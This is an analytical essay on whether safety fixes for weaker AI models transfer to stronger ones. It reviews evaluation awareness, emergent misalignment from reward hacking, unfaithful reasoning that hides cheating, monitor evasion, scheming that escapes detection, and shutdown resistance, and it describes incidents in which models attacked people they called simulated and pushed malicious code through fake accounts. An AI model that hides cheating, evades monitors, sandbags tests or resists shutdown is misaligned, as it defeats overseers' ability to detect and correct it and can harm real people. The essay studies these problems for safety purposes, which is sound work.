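If a model has little ability to cause harm, a reviewer can call the risk low without knowing what the model is inclined to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would succeed in one of every 1,000 attempts at serious sabotage. Even if it were certain to try once, the chance of disaster would be 0.1%. If its successor would succeed in one of every five attempts, that chance could be as high as 20%, so the finding about the first model, though correct, doesn't show that the successor's risk is low.

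Evidence about a model's inclinations would carry over to its successor somewhat better than evidence about its abilities. If tests could establish that the first model almost never attempts sabotage, and the developer trained the second in a similar way, the first result would be a reasonable starting point. But such tests are easier to trust when the model is weak, because a weak model cannot easily hide what it can do or recognize every test. The first claim in the misalignment argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A more capable successor could therefore do more harm, and tests of its inclinations would be harder to trust.

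METR's (2025) review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk also relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. The argument may have been sound both times, but its repeated use is not evidence that the next model will be safe, because each judgment needs a new measurement of ability. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and inclinations change suddenly with scale.

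Abilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to the blog post on the risk report, the company's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. This makes it harder to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the threshold is less useful as a warning.

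### Tests that models recognize

The fourth assumption of measure-then-adjust is that the test of true quality still works on the stronger system. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

If models never misbehave in tests they recognize, the measured rate of misbehavior can fall from one model to the next while the true rate rises, as it can when monitors miss subtler cheats. A model that recognizes 20% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of the others has a measured rate of 8%. If its successor recognizes 80% of tests and misbehaves in 20% of the others, the measured rate drops to 4%.

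Anthropic's incidents suggest that recognizing a test can make a model behave worse, not better as this example assumes. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had correctly said that the environment was simulated. A test would then show more misbehavior than a setting the model believed to be real. But Mythos 5 had reached the same conclusion on the real internet, where its mistaken belief did not protect anyone.

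Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this at AISI using replicas of the institute's exercise. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less pronounced behavior. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

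When models can recognize tests, it is also harder to tell whether a fix worked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a related doubt about companies' alignment benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. In the second case, training has overoptimized the benchmark, which is only a proxy for safety.

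Before the incidents, METR (2026) had warned in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the company's alignment assessment. That assessment had already missed some less serious misbehavior.

### From reward hacking to broader misalignment

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents relies on a habit of exploiting rewards being able to spread into other kinds of bad behavior. The company's paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) had already reported this effect. The researchers taught a model about certain coding exploits, either in the prompt or through further training on invented documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. Models that learned to hack also became misaligned on unrelated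 tests, including tests of sabotage and of cooperation with malicious people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to behave that way.

If small open models reliably showed the same effect, developers could study it with little compute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce it at AISI with four open models. These were Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The models trained on programming-contest problems with three known ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. A model earned four points for passing the tests and one for using the right format.

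In the first version of the experiment, the prompt described the exploits and included an instruction not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. Misalignment was much less common. Four of the most misaligned runs gave misaligned answers between 4.0% and 6.4% of the time, averaged over six tests.

In the second version, the models learned about the exploits from roughly 70,000 invented documents, and the prompt did not mention the exploits. Both Olmo models then learned to hack in each of two runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

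| Run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The effect was narrower than the averages suggest. In the first run, the test of whether the model would frame a colleague accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. The rate on that test also varied widely, from 65% in one run to 39% in another with the same model and settings. For Olmo 32B, the average was significantly higher than after identical training with the exploits disabled. For the first Olmo 7B run, the difference was less clear because the comparison model had also become more misaligned.

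A configuration mistake led to a third version, which combined the documents with the prompt. Every model learned to hack, including GPT-OSS-120B, whose misalignment score fell significantly. A team that had studied only this model would have concluded that reward hacking has no wider consequences, and would have missed the clear warning visible in Olmo 7B.

Model size does not explain the pattern. With documents alone, the smaller Olmo model was more misaligned. In the first version, the larger one had the highest score among the runs with the most misalignment. The GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full training, whereas Golechha and colleagues started from much earlier versions of Olmo in the document experiments. They also used a stricter judge than MacDiarmid and colleagues had, after finding that the original tests counted gibberish and confusion from small models as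 misalignment, so the absolute rates in the two studies are not comparable.

Because the effect reproduced in only some models, positive results from small models are more useful than negative ones. The Olmo runs confirm that the effect also occurs outside Claude, which is reason enough to look for it in any stronger model that has learned to hack. GPT-OSS-120B did not show the effect, but that gives little reassurance about other models because nobody yet knows which feature of the model or its training prevented it.

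Remedies may not transfer either. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced misalignment with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so that it does not learn to associate hacking with disobedience. When Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on Olmo 7B, the inoculation prompts produced the highest misalignment on two of the main tests. They ran each prompt only once, so this may be chance, but the result does not justify using the remedy on another model without testing it there.

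### A penalty that left the hacking and hid it

In the AISI experiment, Golechha and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, the standard restraint on optimization, by comparing two runs that differed only in the penalty's coefficient (0 and 0.02). The models hacked at similar rates. With the penalty, however, the written reasoning was much more often unfaithful, meaning that the model appeared to work honestly on the problem and then submitted an exploit, even though the instructions had told it to make its reasoning match its output.

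One possible mechanism, which the study did not test, is that a KL penalty favors hidden cheating over open cheating. Suppose that the starting model writes ordinary reasoning and then an exploit in 1 of every 1,000 answers. A model that gave only answers of this kind would diverge from the starting model by 6.9 nats. Suppose also that the starting model writes openly about cheating in 1 of every 10,000 answers and then cheats in half of those. A model that gave only answers of this second kind would diverge by 9.9 nats, which is 3 nats more. At a coefficient of 0.02, the difference in penalty is only 0.06 points, but both kinds of answer earn the same reward from the tests, so this small difference could determine which kind the model learns.

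The researchers do not claim to have established the effect, since they had only two runs and did not repeat them with other random seeds. The penalty is also unlikely to be the only cause, because in the third version of the experiment, which seems to have used no penalty, Olmo 32B also hacked without mentioning it. Still, the result is a warning that a team that adds a KL penalty to a small model and judges the penalty's success by reading the model's reasoning could see fewer admissions of cheating while the cheating continued.

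Anthropic had a similar problem with one of its monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning won't work in every case. In the incident with an internal research model, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it.

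## Whether fixing early failures prepares for later ones

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an experience much like Anthropic's. During limited internal use, a model for long-running tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It found that improving results on the new tests led to safer behavior in actual use.

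This is good evidence that a developer can learn from a failure and repair it. But OpenAI could pause the model and try again. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether such repairs prepare developers for a system whose first serious failure would leave no chance to try again.

### The case against relying on early failures

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he founded. It concerns systems so capable that they could kill everyone if they were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers did not intend. The argument runs roughly as follows:

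1. If such a system is misaligned when it first operates at that level, nobody survives to correct the mistake.
2. Developers therefore have to do their trial and error on weaker systems.
3. Some problems do not appear in weaker systems, or return after a first patch.
4. Capability may rise quickly near the dangerous level, so that many of these problems appear at about the same time.

It follows that developers could fix every failure they had ever seen and still be unprepared for the fatal one.

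Yudkowsky's main example of a late problem is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. With little else to go on, he guesses that around half of the problems would first appear after deception does. Another example is a system that has a real chance to overpower its developers, which a weaker system never has. Developers could stage an imitation of that chance, but Yudkowsky expects that training against the imitation would produce only local patches, which would break in a far more capable system.

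Fixes might stop working if, as MIRI's president Nate Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), abilities carry over to new situations better than good goals do. Many tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking, so a system that learns these habits in some fields can use them in others. Soares sees nothing comparable that pulls the system's goals toward what the developers want. He imagines a team that trains systems in video games to follow instructions and accept being shut down. The team concludes that alignment is easy. Then a system learns to reason well far outside its training, works out that being shut down would interfere with its goals, and begins to resist.

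The main evidence for this pattern is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but humans invented contraception once they could reason well enough. This is a single case, and unlike developers, natural selection could not foresee the problem or adjust its methods.

Soares expects measures of alignment to improve before the break, so their improvement would not count against his view. He says he might change his mind if systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a break. But he does not say which thresholds, so the large gains in capability since 2022 cannot settle whether he is right.

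### The case for learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he denies that this prevents them from learning a great deal beforehand. His argument also has several premises:

1. Developers keep training their systems as capability gradually rises, so no method has to work across one enormous jump.
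2. Training favors systems that do impressive things, so a system cannot easily conceal most of its ability. Slightly less capable systems will therefore be visible before the dangerous ones.
3. Researchers can study many alignment problems in those earlier systems, including deception.

Developers can therefore get much of the feedback they need before the critical try. *AGI Ruin* also accepts that weaker systems provide plenty of information, so the disagreement is about how much of it will still apply to more capable systems.

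Christiano also replies to the claim that deception would hide half of the problems. If developers fail to solve deception, they lose anyway, and if they solve it, they can study whatever it was hiding. Suppose they have a 60% chance of solving deception and then a 50% chance of solving the rest. Their overall chance is 30%, whether the other problems were visible from the start or only later. This assumes that discovering the other problems later leaves enough time to work on them. Christiano expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones, which weakens his reply.

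He is not especially optimistic about what developers will do with the feedback. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force them to solve it.

OpenAI's published case depends on a similar premise of gradual change. The company calls it "an advantage for safety" that models have grown steadily more useful, because people can adapt and report what goes wrong (quoted by a commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's post). In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argues instead that researchers need access to systems near human level, because some of the most serious problems may arise only in those systems. Anthropic thus accepts part of Yudkowsky's third premise and treats it as a reason to work with advanced models.

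Jacob Steinhardt, a coauthor of the experiment with stopped cars, takes a position between the two sides. His *More Is Different for AI* (2022) argues that some important failures will be absent from existing systems and may appear too quickly for developers to wait until they see them to respond. But it also argues that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones. Adversarial examples support the second claim. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and much more capable networks have had the same weakness.

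### How often a warning would come in time

The debate resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book divides AI development into a period before AI can kill everyone or resist changes to its goals and a period after it can. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to this sharp division in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He expects different abilities to become dangerous at different times, and misaligned systems to cause growing harm long before any of them could cause extinction. He thinks developers will have many chances to get safety right, though they may waste them all.

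In a comment, Yudkowsky replied that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Another commenter agreed that the two conditions differ but doubted that the difference must matter, since a machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia.

The warning interval, the range of capability between the first detectable sign of a failure and serious harm, makes this dispute more precise. Let w be the width of the interval and s the increase in capability from one tested system to the next. If s is smaller than w, at least one system must fall inside the interval. If s is larger, and the interval is equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the tested systems, the chance of seeing a sign before harm is

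w / s

With an interval of 0.3 steps, a warning therefore appears about 30% of the time. Otherwise, one system shows no sign of the problem and the next can already cause serious harm.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, which is one way to measure the steps between models. Suppose each new model scores 5 points higher than the last, and a failure has a warning interval of 1.5 points. Developers would then get a warning 30% of the time. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured a warning interval on this scale. The index also measures general ability, so 5 points might correspond to a large increase in a particular dangerous ability or to almost none.

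The calculation shows how Barak and Yudkowsky could both be right. Suppose ten unrelated failures lie ahead, each with a warning interval of 0.3 steps. Developers would have a 97% chance of getting a warning for at least one failure, but only about a 6 in a million chance of getting one for all ten.

Developers would then have to learn about the failures they miss from the ones they see. Barak has some grounds for expecting this, since developers can often trace bad behavior to something in training, such as a reward for passing coding tests. If all ten failures had the same cause, fixing it after one warning might prevent the other nine, but fixing nine failures with separate causes would not prevent the tenth.

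Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), argues that the book's conclusions need a sudden jump in AI capability, because continuous progress would allow more than one attempt. She reports that Yudkowsky denies relying on such a jump. Under the formula, he is right on this narrow point, because a warning can be unlikely even with small steps if the interval is smaller still. But he needs a reason to think the interval is that small, and the measurements so far don't provide one. Lawfare likewise lists what will happen before the first superhuman system as one of three questions the book leaves open.

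Predictable progress doesn't help developers much either. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that a predictable trend can still lead to danger. A developer who can forecast a rise of exactly 5 points still doesn't know whether a failure will begin during that rise.

The chance of acting in time also depends on how much evidence a company requires. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's post on safety leaned toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Suppose the first sign appears 3 points before serious harm, but the evidence becomes incontrovertible only 1 point before it. With steps of 5 points, a company that acts on the first sign has a 60% chance of acting in time, compared with 20% for one that waits for incontrovertible evidence.

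### Signs that disappear before the harm

The formula assumes that a sign remains visible once it has appeared. Signs of scheming, in which a system hides its real aims to pursue them later, may not remain visible. A commenter on Barak's post describes systems that can reliably avoid detection once they pass some level X but cannot take over until they reach a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study schemers only below X, but their methods would have to work up to Y.

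Suppose, on a scale like Epoch's, that scheming first becomes visible at 180, disappears from view at 190 and leads to serious harm at 220. The 40 points between first visibility and serious harm cover eight steps of 5 points, so by the formula, a warning would be certain. The developers would train against the scheming they saw, observe none from 190 onward, and might spend six generations believing they had fixed it.

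Barak finds it unlikely that systems would hide so well when they are not perfect at anything else. He also doubts that a system would wait patiently for a later generation to act. With many copies of many models in use, some would probably make mistakes and get caught. This is a reasonable expectation for systems that have only just begun to scheme, but it gives less assurance about systems that learn to hide better each time developers train away the behavior they can see. In the comments, a coauthor of an OpenAI paper on scheming disagreed with him, expecting observed misbehavior to fall to zero by default and look like progress.

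Behavior can also change suddenly while capability rises smoothly. Another commenter imagines a system whose estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only when that estimate reaches 23%. Its behavior would look fine for 22 days, so behavioral tests would give no warning, but a reliable measurement of its estimate would reveal the trend.

Steinhardt's *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (2022) illustrates the value of such a measurement with an example from nuclear physics. Enrico Fermi's first reactor was a pile of uranium that needed 57 layers to sustain a reaction. It was not dangerous at 56 layers, but at 57 it would have killed everyone nearby within hours if left uncontrolled. Fermi knew the threshold from theory and careful monitoring, and he had cadmium rods that could slow the reaction. He ran the reactor at half a watt for a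 few minutes and then shut it down.

The theory told him what to measure. If each neutron produces k new ones on average, a single neutron starts a chain of

1 / (1 − k)

neutrons in total, as long as k is below 1. That is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. The inverse of the total, 1 − k, falls toward zero as the threshold approaches, so an experimenter can extrapolate it. The visible danger gave no warning at all, but the neutron count gave a long one.

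Steinhardt wrote in 2022 that AI researchers had neither a theory like Fermi's nor his ability to measure the risk continuously. They now have some partial measurements, such as the early signs of hacking that Beigi and colleagues found, but no theory to predict the value at which a more capable model becomes dangerous.

### Smaller steps and safety margins

The most direct remedy is to increase capability in smaller steps. With a warning interval of 1.5 points, cutting the step from 5 points to 2.5 raises the chance of a warning from 30% to 60%, and a step of 1.25 makes a warning certain. Smaller steps also let developers catch failures that grow faster, so onset need not be as gradual, and they make each transfer to a stronger system less demanding. The failure must still give some sign before it does serious harm, and the test must detect that sign.

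Developers also have to avoid an irreversible failure at every step. One commenter on Barak's post describes this as a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. If a single large jump has a 10% chance of an irreversible failure and five small ones have a 2% chance each, the total risk is almost the same. Small steps help only if developers learn enough between steps to reduce the later risks.

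Competition makes it hard to keep increasing capability in small steps. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the first developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. A leader that stops to learn after each step may lose its lead.

Testing between releases takes fewer resources, since a developer can examine checkpoints of a model already in training. This too makes gradual onset less necessary but leaves the other assumptions in place. But the tests have to be quick. If a team starts new tests after every 1-point increase in capability, and capability rises another 0.7 points before the results arrive, the team may learn of a sign only 1.7 points after it appeared. A failure with an interval of 1.5 points could already be serious by then. Pausing training until the results arrive avoids this. An unfinished checkpoint may also lack abilities that later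 training or better tools will bring out, so a good result at that stage doesn't show that the finished model is safe.

Safety margins are another way to allow for steps of uncertain size. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so a model that had just passed its tests should be tested again before it reached the dangerous level. This reasoning is sound if danger depends on effective compute in a known way, but some failures in earlier experiments depended on a small share of the training data or on a change in the prompt.

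Leaving a margin makes the transfer assumption less strict, because a limit can be somewhat wrong and still be safe. In the earlier worked example, stopping at half the peak caused only a small loss in the small system and prevented most of the loss in the stronger one. But a developer has to estimate where a danger begins before leaving a margin below it, so margins don't help with failures nobody has foreseen.

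Safety margins also require a working measure of capability. A commenter on Barak's post cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which calls for a halt at a "critical" level of self-improvement until the company has specified safeguards. The commenter asks how OpenAI could safely learn from real-world failures with a model just below that level, which could almost automate AI research. Anthropic already has trouble measuring how close its models are to its early-warning threshold for automated research, because the company's best tests of that ability have saturated. If the uncertainty in a measurement is larger than the safety margin, a developer can use up the margin without noticing.

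### Producing a failure on purpose

Researchers can train a weaker model to show a failure instead of waiting for it to appear, which relaxes the presence assumption. Anthropic did something similar after the 2026 incidents, when it deliberately trained a model on exploitable environments.

Yudkowsky accepts that fixing early failures could help under three conditions. Developers must foresee all the dangerous problems, produce them early, and find solutions that also work on the real problems later. Suppose there are ten independent problems and developers have a 90% chance of meeting each condition for each problem. They would handle any one problem 73% of the time, but all ten only about 4% of the time.

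That figure is probably too pessimistic, because problems overlap and a good solution may work for several of them. It also assumes that every missed problem is fatal. But the 90% for the last condition may be too generous. In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, both the wider effects of hacking and the success of a remedy varied between models. An artificial failure can show that a danger is possible and give researchers something to practice on, but their repair may not transfer to the natural failure.

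The commenter who imagined the system with the 23% threshold also suggests that developers could make it act early by misleading it into overestimating its chance of success. If it overestimated by 5 percentage points, it would act on day 18, when its real chance was 18%, which is still an alarming risk to take for an experiment. If it overestimated by 20 points, it would act on day 3, when its real chance was 3%. The method therefore depends on how much developers can mislead the system, and systems have been getting better at recognizing tests.

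### Keeping some tests out of training

Developers who have a good test for a failure can either train the model to pass it or reserve it for checking whether other training worked. Reserving it helps keep the test a valid measure of that failure.

Suppose half of all training runs produce a sound model, and a held-back test passes 95% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones. A model that passes then has about a 90% chance of being sound. If the team trains on the test instead, flawed models may learn to pass it too. If 99% of sound models and 90% of flawed ones then pass, a passing model has only a 52% chance of being sound.

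Training on the test can still be the better choice if it makes more of the models sound. If it raises the share of sound models from 50% to 95%, a passing model is sound about 95% of the time, even though the test has become nearly useless. But because almost every model now passes, the team cannot tell from the test whether training made more models sound or only made more of them pass. To find out, it needs another test that it did not use in training.

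OpenAI's long-horizon work included such a check. The company improved the model's results on tests built from past incidents, then saw safer behavior in deployment, which served as the separate test. It is reasonable to use deployment as the test when a failure would be small and reversible. For more dangerous failures, a developer would have to train on only some of the known cases and set others aside from the start for the final check.

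Even a held-back test becomes less reliable as a team repeatedly uses it to choose between models. If a team trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best test score, it has done best-of-n sampling with n = 20, using the test as the proxy. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, that is about 2 nats of optimization, even though no version was trained on the test. A second test used only on the chosen version avoids this, provided that the team doesn't go back and choose another version whenever it dislikes the result. A model that recognizes tests may still behave differently on both tests than in use.
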